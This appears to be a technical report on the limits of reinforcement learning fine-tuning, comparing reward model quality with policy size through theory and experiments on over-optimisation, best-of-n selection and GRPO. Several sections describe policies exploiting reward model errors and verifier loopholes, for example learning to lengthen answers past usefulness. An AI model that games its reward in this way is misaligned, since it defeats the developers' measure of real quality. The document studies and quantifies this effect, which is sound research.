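# Reward model quality and policy capacity as limits on reinforcement learning fine-tuning of generative models

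## How a generator is tuned against a reward, and the claim at issue

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained generative model of text, images, molecules or proteins so that its outputs receive a higher reward, a number that measures their quality. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate many examples, but imitation alone does not favour a correct proof over a plausible wrong one. The reward supplies that preference. For chatbots it usually comes from a model of human preferences, and for mathematics from a program that checks the answer. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes other rewards, such as aesthetic scores for images, docking scores for molecules and stability for proteins.

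The gains from reinforcement learning (RL) often level off as training goes on, and sometimes they reverse. This may happen because training maximises an imperfect score, the *proxy reward*, and raising that score doesn't always improve the quality people want, the *true reward*. It may also happen because the generator being trained, called the *policy*, is too small, or because its state before RL, the *base policy*, is too weak to lead to anything better. Better rewards and larger generators both cost money, so it matters which is the limit.

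### Sampling, scoring and updating

In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt, such as a question, an image caption or the target shape of a protein, and produces several outputs, which a reward function scores. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the next round samples from the updated policy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the update for a family of methods as an average, over outputs, of a coefficient times the gradient of the output's log-probability. When the outputs are sampled from the policy itself, an output that is never sampled contributes nothing to that average.

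The score can come from a *verifier*, which marks an output right or wrong. It might compare a final number with the known answer, or run a piece of code against tests. A verifier can pass a wrong output (a false positive) or fail a right one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate or Fate?* that such errors are routine in programming, because unit tests check only a few corner cases.

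Where no such check exists, developers train a *reward model* on comparisons. People, or another model, see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of preferring output a to output b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

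If two outputs have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The reward model is often a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

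Because the model outputs probabilities, it can fail by ranking pairs wrongly, or by ranking them well but being badly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often it is right. A reward model that gives 88% on pairs where it is right 73% of the time has reward gaps about twice as wide as they should be. The labels are also noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

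A widely used algorithm for turning scores into updates is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each output with the others in its group. For G outputs to one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of output i is

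A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

DeepSeek-AI trained the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with groups of 16 answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) finds this weakness most evident on tasks that are too easy or too hard.

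Under this arithmetic, the effect of errors in the reward depends on the ability of the policy. If a question is so hard that all 16 answers are wrong, a perfect verifier produces no update. A verifier that passes one of them by mistake gives that answer an advantage of +3.87, and the whole reward-driven update for the question trains the policy to repeat the mistake.

### The objective and its optimum

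Maximising reward alone has an odd consequence. As Korbak and colleagues show, the best policy under that objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, and this would happen even if the reward were perfect. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from where it started:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π0)

Here π is the policy, π0 the base policy, r(y) the proxy reward of output y, and E the average over outputs drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the same outputs. It measures, in nats, how far the distribution has moved, and the coefficient β sets the price per nat. The optimum has a closed form:

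π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. It becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions match. Uehara and colleagues give the same formula for diffusion models, which generate images and molecules by removing noise step by step. It also holds for human preferences and verifiers alike, since only the source of r differs.

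The ideal policy is the base policy with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its score. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.2, the probability of a right answer grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, relative to that of a wrong one. A base policy that is right 1% of the time would end up right 60% of the time, while one that is right once in 10,000 tries would reach only 1.5%. An output that the base policy never produces stays at zero probability, whatever its reward. A wrong answer that the proxy scores as 1 gains the same factor of 148 as a right one.

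A language model usually gives every string some tiny probability, so the chance of a correct answer is rarely exactly zero. In practice, the barrier is that correct answers may rarely be sampled. For example, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in a group of 16 about 1.6% of the time. Rad and colleagues derive the same barrier from the dynamics of GRPO, where a policy with no chance of answering a prompt correctly never gains one. Both derivations treat each prompt separately, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on easier questions may make correct answers to harder ones more likely.

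Actual training also departs from the formula. PPO and GRPO optimise surrogates that only approximate this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the coefficient β was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of GRPO with no KL term, in line with other large training reports. The size and number of training steps are the main limits on how far a policy follows its proxy when the penalty is weak or absent.

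The formula also shows one way calibration could matter. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so an overconfident reward model pushes the policy further from its base at the same nominal penalty. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels a uniform stretch of the scores but not overconfidence that varies across outputs.

### Selection without training

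*Best-of-n* sampling applies a reward without changing any parameters. It draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Researchers conventionally put its KL divergence from the base policy at log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is an upper bound, not the exact value as many papers had assumed. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, the policy can at most choose the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when n is not too large and every single output is rare, as is roughly true of long texts. Mroueh (2024)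 derived the bound by a more general argument in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

Best-of-n is useful here because the generator stays fixed. If true quality falls as n grows, the proxy must be the cause, since selecting by the true reward could never make the average worse. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

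### Ceiling and rate, level and gain

A defect in training can lower the performance that a run would eventually reach, or it can merely delay it. Khatri and colleagues separate the two by fitting a curve to performance on held-out problems:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and R_C is the pass rate after an amount of compute C. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. The other two parameters describe the rate of improvement: C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

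A slow run is easily mistaken for one with a lower ceiling. Suppose two runs both start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1, but the first reaches its midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours and the second after 4,000. At 4,000 hours, the first is at 52% and the second at 40%. An experimenter who stopped there might well report that whatever distinguished the second run had lowered its final performance by 12 points, when it had only slowed the run. Rad and colleagues built their study of faulty verifiers around this distinction, which they call rate versus fate.

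Factors other than the reward and the policy's size can also affect the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues raised the numerical precision of the network's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same verifier and the same 8-billion-parameter model. Comparisons of rewards or policies must therefore hold precision and similar details fixed.

The curve is also limited because it can only rise. Under a learned reward model, the true reward can rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues measured. For such a run, "ceiling" is best understood as the peak of the true reward.

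The *level* that a policy reaches is also different from the *gain* that RL adds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained by RL alone, went from 15.6% to a level of 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its gain of 62.3 points was about three quarters of the *headroom*, the distance between the base policy's score and a perfect one. A stronger base policy has less headroom, so it can reach a higher level and still gain less. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy performed better but gained less from optimisation, so whether size helped depends on which of the two quantities is meant.

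### Three meanings of policy capacity

The term "policy capacity" causes confusion in this debate because it has three meanings. It can mean the number of parameters in the policy, or starting ability, meaning how often the base policy already produces good outputs. It can also mean the number of parameters left free to train, since developers often freeze most of a network and tune only a small added module.

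A model's parameter count, starting ability and freedom to change during training do not always rise together. A small model trained heavily in mathematics may solve more problems than a larger general one, and a huge model with a tiny trainable module has many parameters but little freedom to change. Of the three, only starting ability appears in the closed-form optimum, through π0. Parameter count matters indirectly, because larger models tend to start stronger and because a network has to be able to represent the target distribution.

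*DeepSeek-R1* shows how a model's size can be confused with its starting ability. Early RL runs on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, while models with 32 billion or more gained substantially, and DeepSeek-AI advised researchers to use sufficiently large models. But RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version, so 7 billion parameters were evidently not too few in themselves. The comparison is loose because the two 7-billion-parameter RL runs probably differed in more than their starting point, but it suggests that some of the apparent need for size was a need for starting ability.

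### The claim in four premises

This report examines advice from a study of protein generators, *From Supervision to Exploration*, in which Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend that designers "prioritize reward refinement before scaling policy size". They compare RL to climbing a hill, in which the height of the summit is the difficulty of the task, the direction of the climb is the accuracy of the reward, and the starting altitude is policy capacity. They define capacity as a combination of model size, representational power and quality of initialisation, although starting altitude corresponds only to initialisation.

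Put as an argument that evidence could support or refute, the advice rests on four premises:

1. Errors in the reward cap the true gain, and further optimisation against the same reward cannot pass the cap.
2. A larger policy does not lift that cap.
3. A better reward does lift it, at lower cost than a larger policy.
4. Once the reward is accurate, policy capacity and headroom become the limits.

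The conclusion is that developers should improve and calibrate the reward before they make the policy larger.

The first premise is about the highest performance training can reach, so evidence that a noisy reward slows training supports it only if the runs are long enough, or the fitted curves good enough, to show where performance levels off. The premise also covers different kinds of reward error. A verifier that randomly marks correct answers wrong may affect training quite differently from one with a loophole that the policy can learn to exploit.

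For the second, the experiment has to vary policy size while keeping the reward fixed, and report level and gain separately. If a larger policy started higher, ended higher and gained the same amount, the result would be consistent with the premise as a statement about gain, but a team that wanted the best final product would still choose the larger policy.

The third premise depends on costs as well as scores. Ten thousand new human comparisons, a stricter test suite and a laboratory assay differ enormously in cost, as do policies of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether to spend first on the reward or the policy could therefore differ between fields, even if the mechanism were the same in all of them.

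The fourth marks where the advice stops applying. If a checker is already close to perfect, the next improvement has to come from the policy or from harder tasks. "Accurate" here has to mean accurate on the outputs the policy produces during training, which may look nothing like the fixed test set used to evaluate the reward model.

Calibration appears in the conclusion but in none of the premises. The premises could all hold for a reward model that ranks outputs correctly but produces poorly calibrated probabilities. The advice to calibrate therefore needs separate evidence that better probabilities lead to better policies when the ranking stays the same.

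## What theory says limits the gain

In the simplest model of a faulty reward, each output has a true reward X and a proxy score X + Z, where Z is random error independent of X. X and Z are normally distributed, with variances σ² and τ² respectively. Selecting outputs with high scores therefore selects partly for high true reward and partly for positive errors.

### Noise that shrinks the gain

Because X and X + Z are jointly normal, the best estimate of X from the score is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of X with the score divided by the variance of the score. The error is unrelated to X, so the covariance is σ², while the variance of the score is σ² + τ². An output that scores s above average therefore has a true reward that is, on average,

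s × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

above the mean. Gao and colleagues prove this identity, and show that it also holds approximately for errors of any shape that stay within a narrow range. If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, the factor is one half, so a proxy score 3 above the mean implies 1.5 of true reward.

The same factor determines how much noise reduces the gain from best-of-n sampling. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is the gain under a perfect reward. If the reward model adds noise with the same variance as the true reward, the scores spread out by a factor of √2, and the top score averages 2.50σ above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. On average, half of that is noise, so the gain falls to 1.25σ. A reward model this noisy would still rank 75% of random pairs correctly.

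Drawing more samples makes up for the loss. Choosing the best of 100 samples by noisy score yields a true gain of 1.77, the same as choosing the best of 16 by perfect score. Reaching that gain with this noise therefore takes about six times as many samples, and the multiple is larger for larger gains. But the noise doesn't cap the true gain or make it decline as more samples are drawn. This holds for any τ², although the number of samples needed rises steeply as τ² grows.

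Gao and colleagues conclude that independent normal noise can't explain their own experiments, in which the true reward rose and then fell. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and optimisation then keeps lengthening answers after extra length has stopped improving them.

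In this model, if all scores are equally noisy, calibration multiplies them by the same factor. This corrects the estimate of the winner's true reward, but best-of-n still picks the same output. Calibration can change the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose σ² = 1 and one output scores 3 with an error variance of 1, while another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their shrinkage factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so their expected true rewards are 1.5 and 1.6, and best-of-n with calibrated scores picks the output with the lower original score.

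### How the number of comparisons caps the gain

A ceiling appears once the reward has to come from a finite amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a stylised model. It has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For any given prompt, each response is admissible as an answer with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses without knowing which ones the prompt will make admissible. The tuned policy sees the comparisons and the prompt and picks a response. The base policy chooses without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. If the tuned policy may move at most K nats of KL divergence from the base policy, then

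gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and keeps the smaller bound. For the divergence, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any function f under a distribution P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let P describe the tuned policy, Q the base policy, and f the reward's excess over μ multiplied by a positive number t. Under the base policy that excess is normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

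gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The bound from the data comes from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others, so choosing an uncompared response yields μ on average. Of the compared responses, at most 2pM on average are admissible for the prompt. Even given the exact rewards of all of these, the policy could do no better than choose the best one, and the expected maximum of N such draws exceeds μ by at most σ√(2 log N). The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

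Suppose p is 0.001. With 30,000 comparisons, there are at most 60 useful candidates on average, and the data-limited bound is about 2.87σ. With 300,000 comparisons, there are at most 600, and the bound rises by 0.71σ to 3.58σ. A further tenfold increase would add only 0.59σ. The bound also indicates when to stop optimising. The data become the tighter limit at 4.1 nats in the smaller case and 6.4 in the larger. The conventional formula equates these to about best-of-165 and best-of-1,630.

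These numbers are upper limits, and a real system could fall well short of them. Aouad and colleagues construct a scheme that comes within a constant factor of the bound by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses. Its guarantee holds only when p√(2M) is at least 4, which for p = 0.001 means at least 8 million comparisons. Label noise doesn't change the upper bound, but it reduces the guaranteed gain by a constant factor.

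The formula does not include the policy's parameter count, which supports the premise that a larger policy does not raise the cap, provided the cap is on gain rather than on the final level. A larger policy may well have a higher μ, and so reach a higher level with the same gain. It may also have a different σ. The model's weakest assumption is that rewards are independent across responses, so that learning the merit of one proof does not help predict the merit of a similar one. Real reward models are useful because they do generalise between similar responses, which p represents only crudely. The slow, logarithmic return on data is therefore more believable than any particular ceiling.

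In this construction, more data raise the ceiling on true reward, while calibration prevents a decline. The proxy is calibrated in the strong sense that it gives every response its correct expected true reward given the comparisons. The average true reward of the responses the policy picks therefore equals their average proxy score, however hard the policy optimises, so true reward levels off without falling. It can fall only if the proxy's high scores overstate what the data support.

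Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This model labelled pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter chat model, and they trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labelled pairs. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest true reward reached at any n. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. When they sampled the labels with realistic noise, which flipped about a third of them, the R² was 0.95 to 0.96.

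The result is good evidence that returns on data diminish sharply, since a straight line in M scored only 0.57 for the smallest proxy with clean labels. It is weaker evidence for the square root, which scored 0.992 in that case against 0.990 for log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The experimenters also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the variety of prompts grew with the number of comparisons. Most importantly, they trained no policy by RL and left that to future work. They only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model.

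### Extreme errors, and errors that depend on quality

Normally distributed noise is benign partly because very large errors are so rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, for example when the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

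With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an enormous proxy reward while barely moving from its base, so a KL penalty hardly restrains it. To build such a policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t. These outputs add at least c to the average proxy score. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises. With the 1/x³ tail, c = 5 and a threshold of 1,000, the policy gives 0.5% of its probability to extreme outputs, and the KL divergence is about 0.07 nats. Raising the threshold to 100,000 reduces the divergence to about 0.001 nats. By contrast, raising the mean of a standard normal score by 5 requires a divergence of 12.5 nats.

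The true reward gains almost nothing from this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its improvement goes to zero along with the KL divergence. They find the same pattern when an optimiser accepts any output that scores above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected true reward of accepted outputs returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error. With light-tailed, independent errors, the true reward keeps rising, as in the normal case.

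These theorems show that a KL penalty does not rule out every bad policy, but they don't show that training finds such policies. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely grow together under a constant penalty, which may leave room for real improvement. They also note that a bounded reward removes the problem, so it does not arise for a verifier that returns only 0 or 1. Such a verifier can still have a loophole, but its errors cannot be arbitrarily large.

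The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 samples from a chat model. They also searched for sequences that the larger model would score unusually highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats from that model, and would raise average reward by about 0.02. One of the plots was ambiguous, and no search can cover all possible sequences, but heavy tails do not seem to be the usual reason RL against a learned reward goes wrong.

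Kwa and colleagues suspect that over-optimisation in practice comes from errors that depend on quality. In their example, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy reward is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for the rest it includes normal noise with a variance of 4. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all outputs with very high proxy scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors. Among outputs that score above 4, mediocre outputs outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to one.

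If a policy accepts only outputs that score above 1, their average true reward is 0.74. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average to 0.32, so the extra optimisation makes the outputs worse. Kwa and colleagues say the average tends to zero as the threshold keeps rising, but direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the accepted outputs concentrate near the upper edge of the noisy band. Either way the average true reward is bounded, whereas independent noise of the same size would let it grow without limit. A reward model can therefore be right on average at every level of quality and still mislead a policy that optimises against it, depending on where its errors are largest.

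### Reward error and starting ability together

A policy that rarely produces good outputs has to rely on the reward model in just the region where data about it are scarce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, made this precise for methods that draw samples from a base policy and choose among them with an imperfect reward. They measure the reward's quality by ε², its average squared error over the base policy's own outputs. To measure how well the base policy π0 covers the outputs of a better policy π*, they use the coefficient

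C = average of π*(y)/π0(y), over outputs y drawn from π*

C is large when π* depends on outputs that π0 seldom produces. For a task with right and wrong answers, let π* be the base policy restricted to its right answers. If the base policy is right with probability q, this restriction makes every right answer 1/q times as probable, so C = 1/q. A success rate of 1% gives C = 100, and a rate of 4% gives C = 25.

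Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases in which the true reward falls short of that of π* by at least

¼ √(C × ε²)

No amount of sampling can bring the worst-case shortfall below a minimum that depends on the reward error and the policy's success rate. Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1 and the typical error ε is 0.1. The minimum is then 0.25 for a policy that succeeds 1% of the time and 0.125 for one that succeeds 4% of the time. Halving the error to 0.05 for the weaker policy also lowers its minimum to 0.125. A fourfold increase in the success rate thus reduces the minimum as much as halving the reward error does.

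An average over typical outputs can hide a serious error on rare ones. If the reward model is perfect on 99% of the base policy's outputs and wrong by a full point on the other 1%, the mean squared error ε² is only 0.01, and a test set drawn from the base policy would barely reveal the problem. But if that 1% consists of bad outputs that receive top scores, optimisation will shift the policy towards them until they make up most of its output.

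This result complicates the premise that a larger policy cannot raise the cap, because a policy that starts stronger has a smaller C and so a smaller guaranteed loss from the same reward error. The result is compatible with the formula of Aouad and colleagues, which bounds the gain over the base policy, while Huang and colleagues bound the distance from a better policy. However, a stronger start may also change ε², because a new base policy produces different outputs, which the reward model may judge less accurately.

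Huang and colleagues find that the shortfall for best-of-n is at most C/n + √(n × ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. The second term rises because a larger sample also tends to include more outputs whose scores are badly wrong. Huang and colleagues also prove that the shortfall does grow like √(n × ε²) in some cases, so the best n depends on the reward's accuracy, which developers may not know for each prompt.

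They also designed a more cautious rule that reaches the best possible rate. It replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The KL-penalised optimum weights outputs exponentially by score, which can greatly increase the weight of a single overrated output. Under the chi-squared penalty, an output's weight grows only in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. With the penalty's strength fixed, the new rule's guarantee no longer worsens as n grows. The KL-penalised optimum can fail to meet that guarantee at any penalty strength.

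In their experiments, the choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of rule. They drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while the cautious rule barely changed it. With the same policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious rule by 12.4%. Larger reward models were not always better. On the harder MATH problems, best-of-n brought an improvement of 41.7% with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, but only 21.7% with the 7-billion-parameter one.

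### When judging is easier to learn than generating

If preference data are the scarce resource, it is unclear whether developers should use them to train a reward model. They could instead train the policy directly on the preference comparisons, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. A reward model can contain no more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and samples that the policy generates later add none.

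Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Any policy implies a reward, namely the log-probability it gives to an output. If the reward model can represent all the rewards that policies can imply and no others, and if training finds the true optimum, then fitting a reward model and running RL leads to the same policies as training the policy directly on the data.

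In practice, the indirect route through a reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts by both routes, using the same comparisons, starting checkpoint and DPO loss. For the indirect route, they drew 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the results to human-written summaries. The starting model, with 1.4 billion parameters, won 26.2% of the time. Direct training raised this to 49.7%, and a second pass over the data raised it to 52.2%. The indirect route reached 56.1% from the original model and 59.3% when applied after direct training, without any new human data.

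Their explanation is that judging is often simpler than generating. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while generating one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simpler functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough for complicated ones. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to train a good judge but not a good generator. RL then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

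Several observations fit this account. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. Swamy and colleagues also tested rival explanations. One was that the advantage came only from more training examples, but nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody measured the complexity of either task, and it comes from summarisation with fairly small models.

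The account gives some support for putting resources into the reward model before the policy, since the same comparisons are more useful for training a reward model than for training a policy. There is little support for making the reward model larger, because in these experiments a larger policy improved best-of-n results but a larger reward model did not. Once the reward model is large enough for the task, its remaining errors presumably come from too little data or the wrong data.

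The advantage should also disappear where judging is as hard as generating, and Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks. In the first, models wrote two-word summaries, which are so short that writing a good one is about as hard as recognising one. The indirect route raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary that the models never saw. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The indirect route changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, whereas a second pass of direct training raised it to 0.358.

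The advantage should also vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy without a reward model. The summarisation data seems to fall far short of that. When Swamy and colleagues varied the share of the preference data used for training, the indirect route stayed 10 to 12 points ahead, even with the full set.

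## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Checking these predictions requires measuring the true reward repeatedly while a policy trains. This is expensive with human raters, because the differences are small and every point on a curve needs many judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. Many later measurements of *over-optimisation*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, use the same design.

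### A large reward model in place of people

The stand-in, called the *gold* reward model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following project. Gao and colleagues defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy by PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family and are small and old by current standards.

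In one of their examples, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers from the policy, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100 answers, it scored one about a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored one about potholes highest, and the gold score went back up to 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

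### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d = √KL, where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the base policy. They set the base policy's average reward to zero and measured true reward R in standard deviations of the gold score. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the training objective. A larger α makes the initial climb steeper, and a larger β makes the gains erode sooner.

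Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy, but the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed a third parameter.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). For RL, the slope is α − β − β log d. Setting it to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

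d* = exp(α/β − 1), R* = βd*

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 (7.4 nats). If a better reward model cuts β to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to d = 4.48 (20 nats). A 20% reduction in β thus raises the best achievable reward by 32%. Part of this improvement requires longer training, since a policy that still stopped at 7.4 nats would reach only 1.63.

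The formula also predicts how much true reward is lost by training for too long. R returns to zero when log d = α/β, where d is e times its value at the peak. In the first example, the entire gain is gone by d = 7.4, or 55 nats, even though the proxy score has probably risen throughout.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and found that larger proxies produced higher peaks in true reward. In the RL runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. The fitted RL curves therefore all pass through the same point at d = 1, where log d is zero and R = α. Very short runs would have shown hardly any difference between these proxies, because the advantage of a larger proxy appeared later, when the true reward kept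 rising for longer.

These results support the premises that errors in the reward model limit the gain in true reward and that a better reward model raises that limit. However, Gao and colleagues did not compare the resources required by a larger reward model with those required by a larger policy.

The amount of data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat guessing. Guessing gives a test loss of log 2, about 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684 and did not improve true reward, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and gave much better policies. The proxies evidently lacked information that more training on the same data did not supply. Surprisingly, larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to get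 past the threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so the figure of 2,000 may be specific to their set-up. They also found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues later addressed this gap with the logarithmic law described above.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the main trends with openly available models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Without the flipped labels, over-optimisation was difficult to observe in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, so label errors seem to make it appear earlier.

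In their replication, Coste and colleagues also trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed. Some were over-optimised and others were not, and the proxy with the worst validation loss was among those that were not. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust, whatever their size. That may be true on average, but validation loss is a poor guide to how robust any single reward model will be.

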